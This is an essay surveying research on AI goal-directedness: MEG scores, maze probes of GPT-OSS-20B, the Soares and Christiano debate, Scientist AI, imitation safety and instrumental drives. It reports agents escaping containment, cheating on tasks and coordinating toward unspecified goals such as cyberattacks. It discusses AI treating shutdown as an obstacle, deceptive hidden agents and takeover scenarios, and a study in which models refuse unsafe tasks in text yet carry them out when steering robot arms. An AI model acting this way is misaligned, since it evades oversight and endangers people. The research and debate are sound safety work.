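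In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves either towards it or away. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, an observer does the following:

1. State the supposed goal as a utility function. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
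2. For every average score that a mouse could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This gives a family of models, from a mouse that moves at random to one that always gets the cheese, without assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Choose the model that best predicts the real mouse. The measure of accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse actually did.
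4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that treats all the options as equally likely.

As a formula:

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*a* | *o*) − log(1/*k*) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, *m* ranges over the models from step 2, *a* is the action, *o* is the observation, and *k* is the number of options. E averages over the system's actual behavior, and Σ sums over its decisions if it makes more than one. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

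In step 2, each model gives an action a probability proportional to e raised to the power β*u*, where *u* is the action's expected utility. β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it goes to the cheese more often.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model has β = log 3, which gives "towards" a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 3 / (3 + 1/3) = 0.9 and "away" a probability of 0.1. Its accuracy is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.325. A coin toss has an accuracy of log 0.5, or about −0.693, which is 0.368 nats lower.

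| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Accuracy of the best model | Accuracy of a coin toss | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.693 | 0.368 |
| 80% | −0.500 | −0.693 | 0.193 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for the 80 per cent case and 0.69 for the 100 per cent case. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. If the mouse goes to the cheese on nine of ten trips, that record is about 40 times as probable under the 90 per cent model as under a coin toss.

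A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because always avoiding it is no accident either. They mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by luck. In one experiment, a policy had to reach a target on a small grid with a cliff. When the target was enlarged from one square to a strip of several, the best possible policy scored lower, because more ways of moving would have reached the target anyway. The score stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so the goal of reaching those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal of reaching any square in the strip.

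A system can get the maximum score for goal-directedness when the observer tests for the wrong kind of goal. For example, any policy that never varies is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, as Shah's twitching robot is towards twitching. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards states of the world, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. A system may also score low because the observer didn't think to test for its real goal.

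MEG can't separate explicit goals from implicit ones, because it uses only the policy and its effects. In a city where no road closes, the route-finding program and its table of first turns would get the same score. Alexander's robot would also score well for destroying blue objects until someone fitted the lens. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the environment can change the score. They suggest that examining a network's internal workings might reveal its goals more reliably, but in 2024 they considered such methods too immature.

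### Looking inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released for anyone to download, move through mazes drawn in text. The model saw the whole maze, including its own position and the goal square, and chose one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls. They made ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each maze.

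The first test compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes in bigger and denser mazes. On open floors every move was optimal, but in the densest mazes only about two-thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

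Then they added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, where two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in an identical maze without a key.

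Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction in the prompt. If so, something besides the objective in its input also influenced where the model went.

They trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict some fact from the numbers passing through the model. One kind of probe correctly identified what was in each square of the maze about 70 per cent of the time, while a simpler probe that could only take weighted sums managed 39 per cent on 11 by 11 mazes. The recovered maps placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

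Another kind of probe was used to predict the model's next moves. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had written out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Using the numbers from before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The map, however, became harder to read after the model had reasoned.

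To check whether the model's behaviour fitted the decoded maps, the researchers computed the best moves on each map and found that 82.5 per cent of the model's actual moves were among them. Agreement between the best policies for the decoded and true mazes averaged 83.9 per cent. Of the moves that were mistakes in the true maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

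This is suggestive, but a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The true maze also explained the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did in most conditions. The researchers suggest this happened because they reduced each blurry position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps did better than the true one, but this also gives a move more chances to count as optimal.

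A goal is explicit only if the system uses it, which a probe can't show. The prompt marked the goal square, so a model might encode its location just from reading the prompt. To test for use, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal numbers with numbers from a maze in which they had moved the model or the goal. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced numbers in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the maze or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The researchers call the causal link between the map and the model's choices an open challenge.

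They also studied only one model on one kind of task. When they hid parts of the maze, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking into known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model. They left the partly hidden mazes for later work because it was too hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internals. They think a score such as MEG describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system.

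Much of their argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now or be willing to eat it later. Whatever goal we name, we can add another condition and ask whether the mouse had that more specific goal instead.

They also imagine a grid with no cheese, where looking for cheese gets the mouse no more of it than wandering at random. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

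Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help, because different systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms. A goal may not even be wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to find cheese while representing only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

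Their argument about fine descriptions shows that a goal score is always relative to a stated goal, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Speed is relative too, and two people who measure a train's speed against the ground will get the same answer. Similarly, MEG has a single value once observers agree on the goal, the options and the surroundings. If two descriptions of a goal lead to different predictions, an experimenter can test them by swapping the cheese for something else that relieves hunger, just as testing with blue doors separates doors from redness. If the descriptions never lead to different behaviour, an observer can use either to predict what the mouse will do.

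MEG gives a score of zero on the grid without cheese, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. This isn't much of a problem, because an experiment that couldn't have revealed the goal should give no evidence of it. MacDermott and colleagues stress that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that the system has none.

Their experiment with 1,000 networks is weaker evidence than it looks, because those networks sorted points into classes and their "goals" were training objectives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives no reason to expect such a network to store its training objective. The result suggests that networks don't encode their tasks in a common way, but a researcher may still be able to read what a particular network represents while it runs, as Arghal and colleagues did to some extent.

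Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests will single out one true description of a goal, and that the mathematics gets much harder once several agents respond to each other. The yellow-seeking mouse also shows the risk of describing what a system represents in terms of what its makers hoped for. But Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the tools only where these are reasonable. Used this way, the measures are enough to judge whether a machine will keep heading for the same place when a road closes.

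### Why a world model is not yet a goal

A predictive model may not be a reliable sign of an explicit goal. Planning requires predicting what actions will lead to, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model.

Their agent receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to *n* sub-goals, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate P just by watching which actions the agent chooses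 for different goals, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method makes the agent bet on how often something will happen. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70 per cent of the time. Someone gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most 50 times in 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have it open more than 50 times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so if it is competent it presses the right-hand button. If the number in the goal is 90 instead of 50, it presses the left-hand one. By trying different numbers, an observer finds that the robot switches at about 70, and so learns how often the door opens without ever pushing it.

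For this door, if an agent handles goals made up of 101 sub-goals with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probabilities is at most about 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals, that limit falls to about 0.02. But Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover anything useful about these probabilities from an agent if we only know that it is good at goals it can reach with its next action.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, never acts at random, and lives in a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to worlds they can only partly see. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent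 at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. The extended result still requires every state to be reachable from every other, which rules out anything irreversible, such as a robot being smashed.

In these theorems, an agent "contains" the probabilities if an observer can work them out from its choices, even if the agent never stores or consults them. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and every history would therefore satisfy the theorems, although it would never predict anything.

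Even an agent that stores and consults a model can do so without having a goal of its own. The model gives the probability of each next state after each action, but doesn't rank those states as better or worse. A driver who wants to reach the hospital and one who wants to stay away from it can use the same map. Richens and colleagues supply the goal as an instruction in the agent's input, then recover the model from that instruction and the agent's choices. Someone who had recovered the whole model would still need to know the next instruction to predict where the agent will go.

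## Whether useful work requires goals

A more practical version of premise 1 is that machines can act without goals, but they need goals to do long and difficult work. For example, a lookup table can play noughts and crosses without a goal, but nobody can write one for curing cancer.

### Wanting as getting past obstacles

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, defended this claim under the name So8res in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, AI systems were bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. They also showed few signs of wanting anything. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. His argument goes like this:

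1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed, a system has to find a way past each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it off towards a different target, it would rarely reach the first one.
3. Heading for the same target despite obstacles is what wanting amounts to in behaviour.

Therefore, a system that can finish long tasks behaves as though it wants things.

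Soares illustrates step 3 with a blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing how it works inside. Such behaviour is close to what "goal-directed" means here, and it requires far more than maximising some utility function, which even Shah's twitching robot does.

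Soares also claims that the target need not be the one the makers trained or asked the system to pursue, though he says he gives even less argument for this. If the target differs, he expects the system to treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) give a fuller version of the claim and restrict it to work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They accept that an AI can safely do simpler jobs, such as writing fairly simple code. People can describe a cure for cancer by its result, but they can't list the steps that lead to it the way a recipe lists the steps for making a cake.

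Barnett and Gillen define a goal about outcomes with a formula:

I(*A*; *G* | *S*) ≤ ε

*A* is what the system does early on, *S* is the later state of the world, *G* is whether the system achieved its goal, and ε is a small number. The left-hand side is the mutual information between *A* and *G* given *S*. It measures how much someone who already knows the later state would learn about whether the system succeeded by finding out what it did. For a cancer cure, the mutual information is close to zero, because a doctor can examine the patient and see whether the treatment worked without knowing how anyone discovered it. For the instruction "follow this recipe exactly", it is larger, because a different recipe can produce the same cake.

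They then argue that a system needs to store the outcome because the alternative, storing a prepared response to every obstacle, is impractical. The table of first turns does this for every junction in the city, but a research project can run into so many kinds of obstacle that it is easier to store the outcome and work out a response to each obstacle as it appears. A system that works out its responses also has some chance of overcoming kinds of obstacle that nobody anticipated.

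Barnett and Gillen don't expect such systems to be perfectly persistent. A walking robot might recover from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. They also accept that a system might pursue an outcome within constraints, such as a rule against killing, but they expect simple rules to have loopholes.

### Whether answering a question means wanting the result

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in the comments that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. If someone asked it the same question about Y, it might use the same skill to answer.

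Christiano accepted that language models already suggest ways around obstacles when people ask. If that counts as wanting, people can change what a model wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous rely on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or easily test for. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mainly because it switched between these two meanings. If someone uses an AI to finish a long task, the person and the AI together "wanted" to finish it by definition, but it doesn't follow that the AI will undermine its owner's safety tests.

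Christiano's reply depends on whether people can get long projects done just by asking questions. Soares had doubted this in an earlier comment, which another reader quoted. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts, because each move depends on what the opponent does, so the person using it has to keep consulting it. In a large project, people would likewise have to keep telling the system what had happened and carrying out its next suggestion, often without understanding it. Soares thought that calling such a system an "oracle", a common name for an AI that only answers questions, would make people feel safer than they were.

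Another commenter saw no problem with asking again at every step. He imagined an AI that works on a project for six months while a person reviews each hour's work and rates how promising it looks. Training on these ratings would teach the AI to take actions the reviewer thinks will help, which isn't the same as pursuing the project's outcome. He granted that this might work much worse than training on results, but thought nobody had shown that it would.

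Soares's first step holds for work such as running a laboratory, but some long tasks are predictable. Copying out an encyclopaedia, for example, takes months but needs very little replanning. Christiano made a similar point about foreshadowing. A writer, human or machine, can choose the ending first, write it down, and check that note while writing the earlier chapters.

The second step also holds, because something has to keep the work on course. That could be a written note, a person who asks the questions, or a short program that keeps sending a language model the same instruction along with the latest news. The third step is a reasonable definition.

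So Soares's argument shows that any system that completes a long, unpredictable task is, as a whole, goal-directed while doing it, but not that the AI model inside has a goal that outlasts the task or differs from its instructions. One of Soares's defenders in the thread more or less accepted this. He wanted to settle first whether the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting things, and then whether people will be able to see and control what the systems want.

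Christiano expected more powerful systems to want things more, but for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in many situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that regularly comes with it.

### Agents working for days

By 2026, people were giving AI agents jobs that ran for hours or days. In one experiment that year, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

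The researchers identified five recurring failures. Soares's argument would predict two of them, drifting away from the instructions and failing to back out of dead ends, in a system that doesn't reliably return to its target. The others were poor judgement about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, and losing track of time and money. A system could have any of these three and still be perfectly persistent, so persistence is at most part of what long tasks require.

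*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests whether persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before the ability to do long tasks. Scores on a simple adaptability test from developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect) with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. But more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so two scores can rise together without one ability depending on the other. The researchers call their results preliminary.

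Agents that work for days are also harder to steer with a prompt than Christiano's question-answering system is. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, described recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks. Some of these may have been instrumental goals that grew out of an ordinary instruction, since an agent that cheats on a task may still be pursuing it. Whoever wrote the instruction still didn't choose those goals. A user can replace the instruction at the start of a job, but that gives no control over the goals an agent adopts along the way.

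### Predicting people instead of pursuing goals

Several researchers have proposed systems that would do useful work without having goals. The simplest is an oracle, which can act only through its answers. But an election forecast, for example, may change how people vote and become self-fulfilling. An oracle rewarded for accuracy might learn to prefer such forecasts. One remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

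Another proposal is to train a system to do whatever a human would do in its place. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that such a system would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity, however advanced it was. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few humans with that control would let humanity die out. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human.

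They then reject six stories about how an imitator might cause extinction anyway:

- **Attention.** To predict people well, some part of the system has to choose what to think about, and it might take over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect the calculation around it. It has no reason to believe that they affect anything else.
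- **Broadcasts.** The system might come to suspect that alien minds are broadcasting the data it learns from, and so reproduce harmful "mistakes" that it expects them to insert. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same explanation is simpler without the aliens.
- **Perfect performance.** The system might conclude that people do things in the best possible way, and copy that instead of what people really do. The reply is that even people's most careful work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to be sure of success, and a good predictor would notice.
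- **Fiction.** The system might find itself continuing a story in which an AI conquers the world. It would then write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would work.
- **Planning.** To imitate people who make plans, the system must be able to make plans itself, and one of them might be to take control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a calculation does nothing by itself. If the plan is to send some emails, nobody has sent them yet.
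- **Deception.** A hidden agent inside the system might imitate people during training and pursue its own ends afterwards. To do so, it would need to believe that it is on a computer that will still exist after training, and nothing about imitating people requires that belief. Training would also tend to replace an agent that only ever approves the imitation with something simpler.

Cohen and Hutter admit that the last reply isn't conclusive. They also discuss only extinction, so their argument doesn't rule out the harm an ordinary human might do. And it applies only to systems that do nothing but imitate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) points out that companies also reward today's leading models for answers that users approve of.

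Their main argument is also weaker for many imitators than for one. The fact that no human has ever taken over the world is less reassuring if an imitator can work alongside a million copies of itself, which no human has been able to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI that merely imitates human goals could outperform people by exchanging information faster and running many copies of itself. Cohen is an author of both papers. They think such an AI could be dangerous if it had an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation.

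It is also unclear whether an imitator would lack goals. Shah gives an AI that imitates a person as an example of one that acts without being goal-directed. Wei Dai objected that to predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation, the imitator would have to do the same goal-directed thinking. Shah answered that the goals would still come from the person. If the person changed goals, the imitator would too, and if it wasn't sure what the person would do, it could watch or ask. He was imagining an imitator that keeps learning from the person. A network that stopped learning after training might keep pursuing the old goal.

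### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues think that a system should explain what people do instead of imitating it. Their "Scientist AI" has one part that comes up with theories to explain its data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities. They propose it as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do, and as a safer way to do research on even more capable AI. Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build it, with 40 million dollars from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

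*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The design centres on a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given its data and some starting assumptions. The paper proposes two main ways of keeping goals out of the Predictor.

The first is to label the data. The Predictor would learn from a record that, on a given date, a company claimed a drug was safe, whereas a language model would learn from the sentence "this drug is safe" itself. The Predictor then has to explain why the company made the claim, which might be because the drug is safe or because the company wants to sell it. It would likewise treat text that expresses a desire as evidence about the writer rather than as an example to follow.

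The second is what they call consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards or corrects the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A Predictor trained this way could still forecast how its own answer would affect an election, but training would never have favoured one result over another.

A separate guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it:

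log-odds(harm if the system answers) − log-odds(harm if it doesn't) > α

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose the Predictor estimates the probability of a certain harm as 1 in 100 if the system answers and 1 in 1,000 if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the difference in log-odds is −4.60 − (−6.91), or about 2.3. If α is 2, the system withholds the answer because the difference exceeds α. People can use the same check on actions that another AI proposes.

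The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous answer could get through if the Predictor understated the harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that does this. They reason that serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. For example, suppose a disaster required 20 particular forecasts to be too low, and each had a 1 in 10 chance of being too low. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Real errors may have a common cause, so the proof depends on the assumptions that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't happen to favour them.

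The result is about a design, parts of which don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list what data labelling must achieve but don't give a method for it. The result doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. The Predictor is also safe only as far as its data show, so it could miss a danger the data don't indicate.

Scientist AI doesn't avoid goals altogether. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*, a paper from September 2026, describes a design in which tasks that call for action go to a separate program, the scaffold. The scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates what they would lead to. This fits the part of Soares's argument that still holds, since the system as a whole is still directed at a goal. If the Predictor really has no goals of its own, the advantage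 is that people can read the goal in the scaffold's code and change it.

### Why people may build goal-directed systems anyway

Even if goal-free designs work, people may not choose them. AI Impacts argues that some goal-directed behaviour is worth money and that systems without goals can't always replace it. A manager who hands over a whole job saves more time than one who has to approve every step. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges most leading laboratories still favour autonomous agents because they hope for quick profits and lower costs.

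In science, for example, *Nature* published research in March 2026 on The AI Scientist, which despite its name is the opposite of Bengio's design. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), the system carries out research by itself, from the first idea to the finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop.

Shah agrees that people will want machines that help them achieve their goals, but argues that this only requires the human and the machine together to be goal-directed. For example, a person could decide each morning what an AI should do that day, and the AI could plan no further ahead than the evening. The pair might pursue a project for years even though the AI never has a goal that lasts longer than a day. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day.

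He also concedes that the arrangement may not last. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, it will probably be best to leave most decisions to the AI, which would then look goal-directed by itself. Barnett and Gillen's figures suggest how strongly people could be tempted to do this. They point out that an AI that made research 30 times as fast would be doing about 97 per cent of the work. If people kept even a tenth of the work and did it no faster than before, the project could never go more than 10 times as fast, however fast the AI was.

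Shah thinks a better argument for giving machines goals is that goals let them find solutions people would never think of, such as move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. Goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for an AI to exceed human performance. Shah suggests some alternatives, such as learning how people reason and then running that reasoning for much longer than any person could. Still, he expects people to build goal-directed systems by default, because what they want from AI is easy to describe as goals.

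These systems may not need to be strongly goal-directed. AI Impacts compares them to horses, which have aims of a sort but don't pursue any of them at all costs. A horse that did would probably be worth less to its owner. Similarly, a company may pay for an agent that works round a broken link or a missing file, but it has no use for one that works round the company's own attempts to stop it. But both behaviours take some of the same skills, so training an agent to finish more of its tasks may increase both.

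## Whether pursuing a goal must have physical effects

In one sense, premise 2 is true of every computer that does anything. An electronic computer works by moving electric charge through its circuits, which gives off heat.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that some of this heat is unavoidable. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states (0 and 1) become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the computer to pay for the lost distinction in heat. The minimum is

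E = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. Erasing roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ bits would therefore give off at least 4.2 joules, about enough to warm a gram of water by one degree. Real chips give off far more heat than the minimum. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could avoid this particular source of heat, but the computers people use erase bits constantly.

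This heat can't support a conclusion about killing because it doesn't depend on the goal. A laptop that draws 50 watts warms the room equally whether it is searching for checkmate or adding random numbers. A large data centre's heat and power supply may well affect its neighbours, but how much depends on the equipment, not on the programs' goals. The physical effects that matter here are those of a system's *output*, and the laptop would give off the same heat if nothing received its output.

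### What a goal is about

Whether a system has to change anything outside the computer depends partly on what its goal concerns:

- A goal may concern the system's own output. A program that tries to write a palindrome succeeds as soon as it has produced one, whatever anybody does with it afterwards.
- A goal may concern a closed formal domain, such as a game or a branch of mathematics, where fixed rules settle what counts as success. A chess program pursues checkmate, and a theorem prover pursues a proof.
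- A goal may concern the outside world. A coffee-fetching robot succeeds only if there is coffee in the right place, and if there isn't any yet, something has to move.

Suppose a chess program plays against itself all night on a computer with no network connection, then deletes its records before anyone sees them. It has pursued checkmate thousands of times without any physical effect. So premise 2 is false if it means that pursuing a goal *must* have physical effects.

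But a system with a goal about a closed domain may still affect the rest of the world, depending on which actions it can consider.

### Why a chess program stays on the board

A typical chess program lists the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and so on for several moves ahead. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences after one move each. A faster processor would let the program look further ahead, but the program can't choose to get one because it can only choose among legal chess moves.

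*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, uses this point against computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that goal-seeking systems will tend to acquire resources and resist interference. According to the post, his argument implies that even a simple chess program is potentially dangerous, since it might seek more computing power or attack its opponents. The post objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its makers defined, so it makes no sense to think that enough computing power would lead a chess program to act outside the game.

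One reply is that someone could extend the search to actions outside chess. The post says this begs the question, but accepts that if someone taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised if the drone killed its opponent.

The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, because more computing power lets them search more deeply but doesn't give them new kinds of move. It fails once the search covers the real world, and many newer systems have no short list of permitted moves. An agent built on a language model can write any command that its computer will accept, so its makers have to work out which commands to rule out, while a chess programmer only has to choose which moves to include.

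People disagree about whether an AI that does scientific research would aim at effects in the world. In one online discussion, a commenter compared research to chess, arguing that a system could learn to produce insights that score well as science without being rewarded for what happened when people used them. Another commenter agreed that the danger comes from aiming at effects in the world, but thought it would be very hard to keep a system that was good at science within such a narrow domain. For example, it might try to get more computers to run a particular calculation.

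### How much a goal asks for

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI is given the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware to work on it. Although the goal is purely mathematical, pursuing it destroys everything nearby.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks this story skips the most important part, which is what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and it can only think during training. It might learn the goal of solving maths problems by any available means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Only a system with the first goal would have a reason to use the Solar System. Ngo is uncertain which goal training would produce by default.

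Ngo argues more generally that outside resources are worth having only if a system's goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them and the system is willing to pursue those resources to extremes. His example is a person who wants a coffee and could order ten to make sure that at least one arrives. Suppose each order has an independent 99 per cent chance of arriving. A second order raises the chance of getting coffee to 99.99 per cent, and a third adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who cared only about maximising that chance would keep ordering. Most people order one, partly to save money but also because their goal is to get a coffee, not to make getting one as certain as possible.

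Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be the wrong term, because the difference is partly in how a system thinks about its goal. He also doesn't claim that small goals will stay small. Humans evolved in small groups, but some now plan for the whole world or for future centuries. Ngo expects developers to want AI systems that can think on that scale too, for jobs such as running a company.

His point is a reason to think a system's effects probably won't spread far, but the system will still have some. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee still moves a cup across a room.

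### Staying still and switching off

Some goals require no movement even though they concern physical things. A robot whose goal is to stay where it is can achieve it on a level floor by doing nothing. A program whose goal is to switch itself off can achieve it with one command.

Someone defending premise 2 might answer that a system may have to act against outside interference to achieve its goal. A drone has to run its motors constantly to stay in one place in the wind, and a machine with the goal of staying off might first try to prevent people from switching it on again. But staying off is a different goal from being off. A machine achieves "be off" when it loses power, while "never be on again" also depends on everything that anybody might do to it afterwards. The second goal is much larger in Ngo's sense, and having a goal doesn't require a system to have the larger one.

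Doing nothing can also have physical effects if other things depend on the machine. If a program that runs a water pump switches itself off, the pump may stop. Predicting what happens requires knowing what the program is connected to as well as its goal.

### From output to motors

An AI can affect the physical world most directly by controlling a machine that moves. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested language models that controlled a robot with two arms. The model receives camera pictures and writes where a gripper should go or what angle each joint should take. Motors then carry out the command, and the model receives new pictures.

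The researchers gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks. One instruction was to put a can, which held compressed air and might explode, on a burner. Another was to put a black brick, actually a lithium power bank, into a pot of water. The researchers kept each model the same and changed only what it controlled. In the text versions, they named the objects and asked the model for instructions or a plan.

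| What the model was asked to produce | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a user, in text | 73% |
| A plan, after being told it controlled a robot, in text | 84% |
| A program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Joint angles for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Gripper positions for a real robot (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |
| Joint angles for a real robot (three models, 252 trials) | 41% |

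One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned down everything the researchers asked for in text, but didn't refuse once when it controlled the real arms.

The models misidentified the objects in many runs, but that can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers listed the objects and asked for a plan in text, the models refused the power bank task in 68 of 70 samples. Given the same list and control of the simulated gripper, they never refused the task. On the real robot, the models went along with the burner instruction in 174 runs and didn't mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models raised these hazards in text.

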